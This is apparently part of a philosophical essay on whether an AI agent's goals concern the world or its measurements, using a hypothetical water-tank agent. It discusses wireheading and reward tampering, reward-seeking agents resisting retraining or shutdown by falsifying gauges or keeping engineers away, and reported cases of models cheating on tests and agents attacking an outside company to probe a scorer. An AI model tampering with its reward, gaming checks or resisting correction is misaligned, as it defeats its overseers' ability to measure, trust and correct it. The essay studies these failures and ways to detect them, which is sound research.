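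Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. In general, it is difficult to distinguish a goal with certain conditions from one with the same conditions and one more. The mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese, and it might want to eat now or to claim the cheese and eat later. The protein alone might satisfy it. Similarly, the tank agent's goal might be a full tank, a full tank of clean water, or a full tank by six in the morning.

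The engineers could test any one of these. To find out whether clean water matters, they could make clean water harder for the agent to get than dirty water and see which it chooses. They could never test everything on the list, but that makes the goal partly unknown rather than subjective. Some questions may have no answer, because training never gave the network any reason to respond one way or the other. A few questions are about language. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether being granted the legal rights to some cheese would satisfy the goal of obtaining cheese. The mouse's behaviour could show whether it would settle for the legal rights, but not whether having them counts as "obtaining".

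Rajcic and Søgaard add that a goal is hard to measure when agents respond to each other. If two mice compete for the same cheese, a mouse that moves away from it may be bluffing or may just have a poor sense of smell. To decide what to do, the other mouse has to model what the first one thinks, including what it thinks about the second. The calculations soon become impractical. They grant that "absence of measurement isn't evidence of absence", but suspect that the modelling framework is inadequate.

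Looking inside the system is also difficult, because different networks can implement the same goal in different ways, and a probe that detects the goal in one may not detect it in another. In one demonstration, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers to predict from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance.

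This result shows only that two kinds of probe couldn't read the task from the raw weights. The networks could still have differed, and running them on examples from both tasks would presumably have told them apart. By Butlin's distinction, these networks also have functions rather than goals, since they don't choose outputs for their later effects.

Rajcic and Søgaard's other internal examples are more persuasive. A mouse may be searching for cheese although it is aware only of searching for something yellow, so its goal isn't entirely in its head. They also cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues on cells in mice that track progress through a task rather than a particular goal. A tank agent could represent how many minutes of filling remained without storing "90% full" anywhere. An engineer who searched the network for a stored goal would find nothing, even if the agent kept the tank full through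 every fault. But the agent's surroundings, history and behaviour are matters of fact, just as its weights are. If we need all of them to identify a goal, the goal is harder to find, but that alone doesn't make it depend on the observer.

Rajcic and Søgaard want researchers to keep the measures but state their assumptions. They recommend running agents in realistic simulations and observing features such as persistence, without first deciding what the agents intend. If a simulated tank agent lifts the float whenever nobody is checking, its engineers have learned something important, however they describe its goal.

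### Banning the word "about"

In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers describes a method for finding out how much of a dispute is about words. He starts with an example from William James, in which a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the trunk stays between them. The man goes round the squirrel if "going round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if the phrase means being in front of the squirrel, then to its right, behind it and to its left. People who agree on how the man and the squirrel moved can disagree only about what the phrase means.

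A dispute is verbal, on Chalmers's account, if it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His test is to ban the expression and its synonyms and see whether the parties can still state part of their disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether O. J. Simpson is a murderer can still disagree without the word "murderer", for example about whether he used a knife on his ex-wife. A dispute about whether Pluto is a planet may disappear once "planet" is banned.

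If the two engineers could not use the words "about", "represents", "refers to" and "directed at", they might still disagree, and over quite different things.

| What they still disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Whether the agent will open the valve if the float jams and the pressure sensor reads "empty" | Jamming the float |
| Whether it would lift the float if that were cheaper than filling the tank | Offering it the chance |
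| Whether the reward depended on the gauge or on a dipstick | The training record |
| Whether it succeeded when it left the valve shut over an empty tank with a jammed float | Possibly nothing |

The first three rows are empirical questions, even if the tests are hard to carry out on an agent that recognises them. An engineer who says that the goal is about water is usually making some predictions of this kind, which can turn out to be false.

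The last row differs from the others because the engineers could agree on every movement the valve would make, every weight in the network and the whole training record, and still disagree about whether the agent succeeded. Observing more behaviour wouldn't settle this, because they would already agree on all of it.

Chalmers suggests replacing a disputed word with several new ones, each with a stipulated meaning. The engineers could say that the agent succeeds₁ if it does what its designers intended, succeeds₂ if it does what earned reward in training, and succeeds₃ if it achieves the outcome that its choices promote across a stated set of perturbations. If the tank is empty and the float is jammed at "full", the agent has failed₁ and succeeded₂. Whether it has succeeded₃ is an empirical question, because it depends on what the agent would do with better evidence or a chance to tamper. If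 the engineers agree on all three verdicts and still argue about whether the agent *really* succeeded, their dispute is probably verbal.

Verbal disputes can still matter, as Chalmers says of laws and contracts. If the building's owner has paid for an agent that "successfully manages the water supply", a court may have to decide what that means. Chalmers's method of banning the disputed word can also miss a real disagreement. If a language's only moral word were "good", people barred from using it might have a real moral disagreement but no way to state it. Someone might argue that an agent's own success is a basic notion of this kind, which none of the three substitutes captures. That is easier to believe of a person than of a valve controller, but Chalmers's method doesn't rule it out.

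Chalmers also points out that a dispute over the same sentence can be verbal between one pair of people and substantive between another. The dispute between Shea and Egan seems to be partly verbal and partly substantive. If they stopped using the word "content", they could agree about what triggers the frog's tongue and which food kept its ancestors alive. They would still disagree about whether causal facts single out one condition independently of the theorist's interests, and Egan insists that this is a substantive issue. But this disagreement is about explanation, and they could still make the same predictions about the frog's behavior.

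### Domes over barometers

The difference may be a matter of degree. In *Defining AI wireheading*, Armstrong imagines an AI that controls the weather and gets a reward for increasing air pressure. It would clearly be wireheading if it rewrote its reward counter or set the world's barometers to record high pressure. Armstrong says the same of building a small dome around each barometer and pumping in air. But if the AI built a single dome around the whole planet and pumped in air, it would actually raise the pressure. The small domes could grow until they merged into the large one, so the cases range smoothly from clear wireheading to something that clearly isn't, and some in between must be ambiguous.

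One commenter replies that the ambiguous cases may never arise, because a small change in what an agent values can cause a large change in its best plan. The commenter claims that if one utility function favours small domes and another favours a planet-sized dome, no reasonably simple utility function between them would lead the AI to build medium-sized domes.

We can check this with a simple model. Let a be the share of the planet under domes, and suppose that covering the barometers takes only a tiny share, a₀. The AI gives a weight of λ to the share of the planet with raised pressure and 1 − λ to raised pressure at the barometers. If domes cost c for each unit of area, then for any a of at least a₀ the result is worth

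$$(1-\lambda)+\lambda a-ca$$

This rises steadily with a if λ is greater than c and falls if λ is less than c. The AI therefore builds either the smallest domes that will cover the barometers or one dome over everything. A slight increase in λ past c switches the AI from one extreme to the other, as the commenter predicted.

But this depends on the cost. Suppose larger domes are disproportionately expensive, so that the total cost is a²/2. The value is then

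$$(1-\lambda)+\lambda a-\frac{a^2}{2}$$

which is highest at a = λ (provided λ is at least a₀). An AI with λ = 0.25 covers a quarter of the planet, and one with λ = 0.5 covers half. The utility function is no more complicated than before, so the commenter's claim isn't true in general. It holds when domes cost the same per unit of area however large they are, or get cheaper.

Even when an agent's choices do jump, what lies behind them may vary smoothly. Consider a tank agent that gives a weight of λ to a full tank and 1 − λ to a full reading. As before, complete success is worth 10 and jamming the float costs 1. Let k be the cost of filling an empty tank. Filling is worth 10 − k, because it achieves both things, and jamming is worth 10(1 − λ) − 1. The agent therefore fills the tank if

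$$k<1+10\lambda$$

At the earlier cost of 3, every agent with λ above 0.2 fills the tank and every agent with λ below 0.2 jams the float. An engineer who tested them only at that cost would see two sharply different kinds of agent. If the engineer raised the cost, an agent with λ = 0.3 would switch to jamming at 4, and one with λ = 0.7 would switch at 8. The cost at which an agent switches measures how much it will give up for the water, which is a matter of degree.

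Another commenter on Armstrong's post remarks that the borderline cases are a matter of how we define words, not uncertainty about the world. That seems right for an agent with a known λ of 0.3. We know what it will do for any given cost, and whether to say it "cares about the water" is up to us.

### Distance, range and reliability

A single weight is still too simple, because agents can differ in more than one way. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* describes AI agents by a profile with several dimensions, including goal-directedness, autonomy and long-term planning. World-directedness also needs a profile, which should include how distal the goal's object is (water at the taps is more distal than the level in the tank), the range of perturbations across which the agent keeps pursuing that object, and how reliably it does so within that range.

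Take three hypothetical agents that work in the same building.

| Agent | What it pursues | Conditions in which it does so | Success rate in those conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Full tank | Normal operation, jammed float | 99% |
| B | Full tank | Normal operation, jammed float, rewired sensor | 80% |
| C | Water at the taps | Normal operation | 95% |

We could safely call one agent more world-directed than another if it did at least as well on all three dimensions and better on one. No pair in the table meets that standard. B copes with more kinds of fault than A but is less reliable. C has the most distal goal but the narrowest range.

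B's 80% may reflect poor competence rather than a weak goal about the water. The engineers can't measure range just by counting faults, because they could count "jammed float" as one fault or as a hundred, one for each reading at which the float might stick. But B's range is wider than A's because it includes everything in A's. If A could also cope with a leaking pipe and B couldn't, neither range would include the other.

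The engineers could still rank the agents by combining the dimensions into one score, but they would have to decide how much each dimension should count. Suppose the owner wants only a full tank, and A leaves the tank empty whenever someone has rewired the sensor. If a fraction q of all faults are jammed floats and the rest are rewired sensors, A fills the tank after a fraction 0.99q of faults and B after 0.8. A does better if q is above about 0.81, and q depends on the building rather than on the agents. A would probably be the better choice for a building where the floats freeze every winter, and B for one where vandals can reach the wiring.

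## What the answer changes about wireheading risk

The building's owner may not care what the agent's estimate represents, but will want to know whether the agent will wedge a brick under the float and let the taps run dry. It is not quite right that a goal about the water would rule this out or that a goal about the gauge would lead to it, though both seem plausible. Part of the trouble is that people use the word "wireheading" for different things.

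### What counts as wireheading

Armstrong's weather-controlling AI, which gets a reward for raising air pressure, could rig barometers or build small domes around them. It could also threaten the people who decide on the reward, which *Defining AI wireheading* counts as wireheading too. If it instead filled the atmosphere with carbon dioxide, the pressure really would rise, so Armstrong calls that a failure of alignment but not a central example of wireheading.

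His definition starts from the designers' goal, which may be implicit. An agent wireheads if it manipulates a narrow channel that the designers use to measure that goal, instead of moving towards it, and the channel then stops measuring the goal. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures, as a barometer is much smaller than the atmosphere.

Deciding what counts as wireheading takes some judgement. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent learned to circle and hit the same targets for points instead of finishing the course. Armstrong thinks this probably isn't wireheading, since much of the game consists of hitting targets. He would be more willing to call it wireheading if an agent found a similar trick in a corner of SimCity, where the score should reflect how well the player runs a whole city.

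Putting the brick under the float still counts as wireheading by this definition, but filling the tank with muddy river water doesn't, because the gauge correctly shows a full tank, even though nobody can drink the water.

Whether an AI's behavior counts as wireheading depends on what its designers want. Armstrong (2019), in *Wireheading is in the eye of the beholder*, describes an AI whose reward depends entirely on whether a human tester presses a button. The AI tricks the tester into pressing it, which looks like a clear case of wireheading. But if the tester is a meddlesome government inspector, and the designers want the button pressed so that the inspector will leave, then the same software is doing what they wanted. Armstrong concludes that wireheading is not a natural category and can only be defined relative to some desired goal.

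Whether an agent's behavior counts as "wireheading" seems to depend on its designers' purpose, because the word describes a mismatch between what the agent does and what someone else wants. The same behavior can stop being wireheading when that purpose changes. For example, using a brick to make a tank's gauge read "full" would suit an owner who sells gauges and only wants to show customers the needle in that position. But the agent's own goal doesn't depend on the designers. If an AI's goal is a pressed button, it will try to trick the next tester too, whoever that is.

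In a comment on *Defining AI wireheading*, Tom Everitt avoids the term "wireheading". He uses "reward hacking" for any case where the reward an agent observes differs from its true performance, and divides this into two types. In reward gaming, the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward. In reward tampering, the agent modifies that process, for example by interfering with its observations, the reward function, or the preferences of a person who gives feedback.

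Filling the tank with muddy water is gaming, because the reward rule doesn't mention cleanliness. Lifting the float, or lowering the threshold in the reward program from 90 to 0, is tampering. To compare which agents would choose which of these actions, we add one more candidate goal, a high value of R, the reward number that the program stores. Suppose that in each case below, the agent can only choose between filling the tank with clean water and one other action that takes less effort.

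| Action | High W | High S | High R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill the tank with muddy water | Attractive | Attractive | Attractive |
| Lift the float | Useless | Attractive | Attractive |
| Lower the program's threshold to 0 | Useless | Useless | Attractive |

Another commenter on Armstrong's post asks why wireheading should be separated from other reward hacking, since a reward that matched the real goal would prevent all of it. A third replies that different failures may need different remedies. The table supports this reply. Locking the float in a steel case would stop an agent with the goal of high S from lifting it, but would do nothing about the mud. An agent with the goal of high W doesn't need the case, but the engineers would still have to teach it about mud.

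### The argument that reward learners will tamper

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a sufficiently advanced agent that learns from reward would probably intervene in whatever process provides the reward. In an article for a general audience in The Decoder, Cohen and Hutter concluded that deploying such an agent "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

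Their argument starts from the same ambiguity as in the tank example. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses about its reward: that it follows the water level (the distal hypothesis) or that it follows the gauge reading (the proximal one). The designers would like the agent to believe the distal hypothesis, but the data don't favour it. An agent that plans far ahead has a reason to find out which is true, and it can do so by jamming the float once and seeing whether reward follows the water or the gauge.

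We can work out how plausible the proximal hypothesis has to be before the experiment is worthwhile. As before, reward for a run is worth 10, filling the tank costs 3 and jamming the float costs 1. Let p be the probability the agent gives to the proximal hypothesis, and suppose N more runs will follow this one. If the agent experiments and the proximal hypothesis is true, it gets 9 now and 9 in every later run. If the distal hypothesis is true, it loses 1 now and goes back to filling the tank for 7 a run. Experimenting is better than always filling if

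$$p(9+9N)+(1-p)(-1+7N)>7+7N,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad p>\frac{4}{N+5}$$

If no runs follow, the agent has to be more than 80% sure of the proximal hypothesis. If 100 runs follow, 4% is enough, and if 1,000 follow, less than half a per cent is enough. The experiment's result isn't in doubt, because the program does read the gauge.

The calculation applies to an agent whose goal is reward, whatever reward turns out to depend on. An agent whose goal is high W might run the same experiment out of curiosity, learn that reward follows the gauge, and go back to filling the tank, because reward isn't its goal. So the ambiguity in the data raises the question of what a reward-seeking agent should believe about its environment, and also whether training produces a reward-seeking agent at all. The argument is strong on the first question but needs a separate premise about the second.

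A defender can fairly reply that any agent that seeks reward has a reason to tamper, whatever its motive. It might want reward for its own sake, because it is competitive, or because it thinks high reward will keep the engineers from replacing it. This widens the class of dangerous agents, but the class still excludes agents that don't seek reward at all.

Some people on AI safety forums make the more extreme claim that a reward learner would naturally end up setting its reward counter to the largest number it can hold. On this view, the agent is maximising the number and has no preference about how it is produced, so it gains by disconnecting the number from the world. It would then have nothing left to do, so it would be useless but fairly harmless.

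The first half of this claim makes the same assumption about the goal. An agent that judges plans by predicted water level gives a low score to overwriting the counter, as it did to rewriting its scoring code. The second half overlooks that the agent chooses its plan before the overwrite, when it can still account for the risk that somebody might reset the counter. It would therefore have reason to guard against a reset first, and its precautions could do serious harm.

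### Foreseeing a temptation and declining it

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Steven Byrnes gives a reason to doubt the missing premise. He argues that an agent that learns a model of the world and plans with it is generally trying to do something other than maximise its reward.

He imagines a planner called DEDRA, who starts with no desires, and a demon that can edit them. The demon compares the reward that arrives with how much DEDRA desires what is happening. If the two differ, it adjusts how much she desires whatever she is thinking about. The demon stands for the learning algorithm and understands nothing about the world. Together they form a reward-maximising system, but DEDRA herself pursues the concepts in her world model that the demon has made desirable, such as candy or friendship. Her own reward signal could become desirable too, but only if she has a concept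 of it and the demon happens to give that concept some credit.

Byrnes therefore distinguishes a weak wireheading drive, wanting more reward when other things are equal, from a strong one, caring about nothing except reward. He suggests that nearly all humans have only the weak drive.

One of his reasons for doubting that a strong drive would develop is that the first concept to predict a reward tends to keep the credit. A simple learning rule shows how. Let $v_W$ be the desire attached to "the tank is full" and $v_S$ the desire attached to "the gauge reads full". When the agent gets a reward r with both concepts in mind, each desire changes in proportion to the error

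$$e=r-(v_W+v_S)$$

Suppose r is 1 and the agent at first has only the concept of a full tank. Then $v_W$ rises to 1, where the error is 0. If the agent later discovers the gauge, the error is still 0, so $v_S$ stays at 0. An agent that has both concepts from the start, and learns about them at the same rate, ends up with 0.5 for each.

The second agent has a weak wireheading drive. It resembles an agent in the earlier model of mixed goals that gives a full tank a weight of λ = 0.5. An agent in that model fills the tank if doing so costs less than 1 + 10λ, so this one would fill it at any cost below 6 and lift the float instead at higher costs. At the usual cost of 3, it would fill the tank and nobody would notice the drive.

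For the rooftop tank, the same rule could easily work against the designers. The gauge reading is an input to the network, so the agent may well have a concept of the reading before it has any concept of water. In that case $v_S$ would get all the credit and the desire $v_W$ would never form. Byrnes notes that learning may favour simple functions of sensory input over more abstract concepts. He also thinks that credit may go mainly to signals that come slightly before the reward, which counts against the reward signal but not against the gauge. His account is therefore a good reason to doubt that agents will generally have the goal of high R, though he leaves open whether a robot would want to grab the remote control that sets its reward ("It might or might not want to"). The account does little to change how likely the goals of high W and high S are.

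An agent that declines to wirehead may also change its mind after trying it once. *AGI and Wireheading*, a forum thread on brain-like AI, explains why using the example of human addiction. The thought of a pleasure we have never had attracts us only weakly, and concern for our families can outweigh it. Once we have tried it, the brain has a record of the enormous reward that followed the thought, and keeps bringing the thought back. In Byrnes's terms, the first try produces a large error, which triggers the demon. The thread warns against giving an immature system easy access to its own reward. A tank agent with frozen weights could knock the float by accident without its goal changing, but one that was still learning might acquire a new goal.

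In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues question whether an agent's present goals would lead it to reject wireheading. They imagine an implant that would make every moment ecstatic, but switch off long enough for its owner to eat and sleep. People who add up future reward will accept it, while those who judge it by their present goals will refuse. Herd and colleagues find the argument from present goals sound in the abstract but not entirely convincing. Predicting the consequences of each plan takes far more computation than relying on a learned sense of what tends to be rewarding, so an efficient agent will probably do some of each. People have also found new pleasures rewarding in the past, and may already desire "a new, easy source of pleasure" in general. Their present desires would then favour the implant before they had tried one.

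This seems to be the best objection to relying on present desires, because it doesn't require the agent to make a mistake. A tank agent could have learned to like quick ways of getting a full reading, and using the brick would appeal to it as soon as it thought of the idea.

### Goals that only seem fulfilled

An agent's goal can also be satisfied while the tank is empty, even if the agent hasn't tampered with anything. Herd and colleagues describe representation drift, in which an agent's goal stays the same but its categories change as it learns. For example, someone who wants to protect pets will start protecting cows as well as cats and dogs if they come to think of cows as pets.

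Suppose the tank agent keeps adjusting its estimate to match the gauge. Over a year, limescale stiffens the float until it reads 90 when the tank is only 60% full, and the estimate drifts with it. The agent still opens the valve whenever it estimates that the level is below 90, and it would refuse to have the float lifted, but the taps on the top floor run dry. Its actions still serve what it takes to be a full tank, but its estimate no longer matches the actual level. An engineer who checked only for tampering would find nothing wrong, and locking the float wouldn't help. Someone would have to check the agent's estimate against a dipstick now and then.

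There is also a deliberate version, which Herd and colleagues call representation hacking. An agent that values fluffy bunnies might decide to simulate them because that is easier than looking after real ones. This is cheating if its goal is about animals with bodies, but not if its concept of a bunny has expanded to include good simulations, because then the simulation achieves the goal. Herd and colleagues recommend that agents judge actions by their current goals, and that designers define those goals so that no simulation could satisfy them. Everitt and Hutter's theorem about utilities that ignore delusion shows why this would work, but it doesn't make such goals easier to define.

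The remedies also conflict. If designers fix a goal in advance, the agent has less reason to hack it, but a change in the agent's concepts can leave the goal pointing at the wrong thing. Goals that spread by association survive such changes better. A Christian who loses their faith may go on helping the poor because they have come to value it for its own sake. But the same process can also lead an agent to value a convincing simulation or a high reading.

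### Self-grading and cheating in language models

In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) tested what happens when a model controls its own reward. They trained two fairly small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on single-digit arithmetic, classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and summarising news articles in a sentence. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it graded itself the same way, but its reward came from an outside score.

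When Llama's own grades set its reward, its reward on the summaries rose to about 0.95, while its outside score stayed near 0.05. The outside score was about 0.20 when it set the reward and the model didn't grade itself. Africa and Ting measure grade inflation as the average grade minus the average outside score. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 when the grade was the reward and 0.55 when it wasn't, so control over the reward accounts for about 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the other 0.55 to overconfidence, but some of it may come from the outside score, ROUGE, which compares a summary's wording with that of a reference summary and can give a low score to a good summary in different words. On arithmetic and film reviews, where the right answers are clear, models whose grades didn't affect the reward showed almost no inflation or slightly underrated themselves.

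The experiment shows that training will produce inflated grades if it rewards them. It doesn't establish what goal the models had, or whether they had any goal concerning grades. In the self-graded condition, the reward didn't depend on the quality of the summary, so training couldn't teach the model to write better ones. It reinforced high grades whenever the model gave them, and a habit of giving high grades would produce the same results as a goal. A further test would be to tell the trained model that an outside examiner will now set its reward and will penalise inflated grades. A model that was seeking reward should lower its grades if it believed this, while a model with the habit, or with the goal of a high grade for its own sake, would keep inflating them.

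More capable models have found ways to cheat without being given access to the record of their scores. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same kind of set-up. METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. For example, the model sometimes obtained hidden information about how its work would be checked.

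METR tried to estimate the task length, measured by the time a skilled person needs, at which the model fails half the time. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR regards none of these figures as robust. They illustrate Armstrong's point about the beholder, since the model's behavior was the same in all three calculations and the testers' definition of success changed the estimate more than twentyfold.

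A model whose only goal was working software would have little reason to look for the hidden checks, so the cheating is some evidence of a goal closer to the score. But METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of instructions also affect how often models cheat. A model might interpret its instructions as a request to pass the tests by any means, and would then be cheating to do what it took the user to want. To distinguish these goals, a tester could give the model a task with a faulty check and tell the model about the fault. A model whose goal was working software would submit the correct program and fail the check. METR wasn't looking for this distinction because it was measuring the model's capabilities rather than its goals.

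In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible. The investigators concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

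This case rules out more than the other two. The agents soon worked out how to produce the expected answers, but kept working because they thought the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. So having the answer wasn't their goal. Nor could they have been pursuing only an honest solution, at least where they knew that none existed, because an agent with that goal would have reported the problem or given up. The goal that best fits their behaviour is a passing verdict. As METR understands it, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check that worried the agents, so the agents were acting on their beliefs about the scorer, as we would expect under any goal.

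It is less clear whether the agents wanted the verdict for its own sake. Training may have left them with a general habit of persisting until something counts as a pass, or they may have wanted whatever a pass normally brings. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group, which seems odd if each cared only about its own score. But some of these agents believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they had little to lose. The evidence is also limited because the investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and delegated much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable.

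The incident also shows that a proximal goal, such as a goal about a measurement, can require as much planning and as much interference with other people's property as any other goal. The scorer's verdict is more proximal than a properly completed task, but the scorer was a separate system in the outside world, and the agents spent days working together trying to learn about it.

### Whether goals about the world are safer

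Even if engineers succeed in giving an agent a goal about water, it could still be the wrong goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes what can happen when designers reward steps towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In one example, an agent steering a bicycle got a reward for moving closer to its destination rather than for reaching it. It learned to circle the destination at varying distances, collecting reward indefinitely. Such rewards are tempting because they give the agent more frequent feedback, which speeds up learning.

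In the tank example, the engineers might add a reward of 1 for every minute that water flows in, and 100 for a full tank at the end of the day. If the tank takes 45 minutes to fill, an agent that fills it and shuts the valve gets 145. An agent that also opens the drain can keep the water running for all 1,440 minutes of the day and get 1,440, but the tank will be empty and the building will have no water. This can happen even though every instrument works and the agent's goal, if it is inflow, is about the world.

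A commenter on *Defining AI wireheading* points out that higher air pressure also shields the ground from cosmic radiation, so an AI trained to raise the pressure might acquire the goal of protecting the Earth from radiation. It could then enclose the planet in an iron shell, even if it had no radiation sensors, and protecting the barometers would not prevent this.

World-directed agents can also have reasons to falsify a measurement. Suppose the engineers want the tank only half full in winter and plan to retrain the agent with a reward for readings near 50. An agent that wants a full tank and understands the plan could rig the gauge to read 50 while keeping the tank full. It would then get the new reward and keep its original goal. Byrnes expects something similar of DEDRA, who by default would sabotage the demon as soon as she could, because the demon might change what she cares about.

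Agents with proximal goals may also want to control the channel for a simpler reason: other people can restore it. Suppose an agent wants a full reading over the next 1,000 days, and gets 7 points for each day it fills the tank and 9 for each day it jams the float. If it jams the float, there is a one in ten chance each day that engineers will come up to the roof and remove the agent for good. It can then expect about ten days of full readings, or about 90 points, compared with 7,000 for filling the tank every day. But if it can also keep the engineers off the roof, it gets 9,000 points from jamming. So a far-sighted agent of this kind will either fill the tank every day or take over the roof, and it would give up as many as 2,000 points to take over the roof.

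Herd and colleagues argue that a very capable agent that had rigged its own motivation would want to go on existing for as long as possible, and could have a motive to get rid of people because they might always interfere. The forum thread *AGI and Wireheading* makes the milder claim that a wireheading AI which could still think normally would presumably want control of its off-switch. Both arguments depend on the agent caring about future reward and being able to plan for it. An agent that wanted a full reading only for the present minute would jam the float at the first opportunity and do nothing to stop the engineers from undoing it.

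| Goal | Reason to falsify the gauge | Reason to repair the gauge | Reason to keep engineers away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full tank for years to come | Only to avoid being changed or stopped | Yes | Only to avoid being changed or stopped |
| Full reading for years to come | Yes, if it won't lose control of the gauge | Only if it reads too low | Yes, once it has jammed the float |
| Full reading this minute | Yes | Only if it reads too low | No |

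If the designers have chosen the right outcome, a world-directed goal has a clear advantage, because an agent that needs a working gauge has a reason to report a stuck float. But the worst outcomes may depend more on how far ahead an agent plans and whether it will let people correct it than on how distal its goal is.

### Training and safety claims

Training can favour the water level over the reading only if the two sometimes differ and the difference affects the reward, as it would if the engineers made surprise checks with a dipstick. Suppose the agent can jam the float in training, and that with probability a the engineers check the tank afterwards. If they find it empty, they withhold the reward of 10 and impose a penalty of F. Jamming the float is then worth 9 − a(10 + F) on average, and filling the tank is still worth 7, so filling is better if

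$$a>\frac{2}{10+F}$$

The engineers have to check more than one run in five if there is no penalty, but one in fifty is enough if the penalty is 90. The checks also have to be unpredictable, or the agent will learn to fill the tank only when it expects a check.

This training removes the simple goal of a high reading from the candidates, but it adds the goal of getting a high reading and not getting caught. An agent with that goal will do just as well as one that wants a full tank. Africa and Ting give a similar warning about taking self-grades out of the reward. Removing them took away the immediate incentive to inflate the grades, but a model that understood its situation might still inflate them to influence whether people trust or deploy it.

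METR therefore finds visible misconduct partly reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment were fairly overt, and OpenAI detected and reported incidents of its own, so METR thinks more dangerous tendencies would probably have come to light too. It approves of OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, because such training could teach the model to hide its intentions. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to evade detection. OpenAI had to review and approve METR's account before publication, but METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

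For the tank, the engineers could keep one instrument out of training altogether, such as a second dipstick whose readings never affect the reward, and use it only to find out what the agent does. They would have to be careful about how they used the results. Suppose an agent with the wrong goal has a 5% chance of passing the final check. If the engineers respond to each failure by training a new agent from scratch, and every agent they train has the wrong goal, the chance that one of the first 20 will pass is

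$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 0.64$$

The check would by then have become part of the selection process, and the engineers would need another one.

If having a world-directed goal means tracking and pursuing an outcome across a stated set of perturbations, a safety claim has to state the set. "The agent cares about water" is too vague for the owner to rely on. The engineers could claim that the agent kept the level above 90% in at least 95% of trials in which the pressure sensor worked and either the float had jammed or the agent knew it could lift the float. They should also say whether the agent could tell that these were tests. Anyone can check such a claim and see what it leaves out, such as muddy water, a plan to retrain the agent, or a failure of both instruments at once. If the owner later replaces the float with an ultrasonic sensor, the engineers will have to retest the agent.
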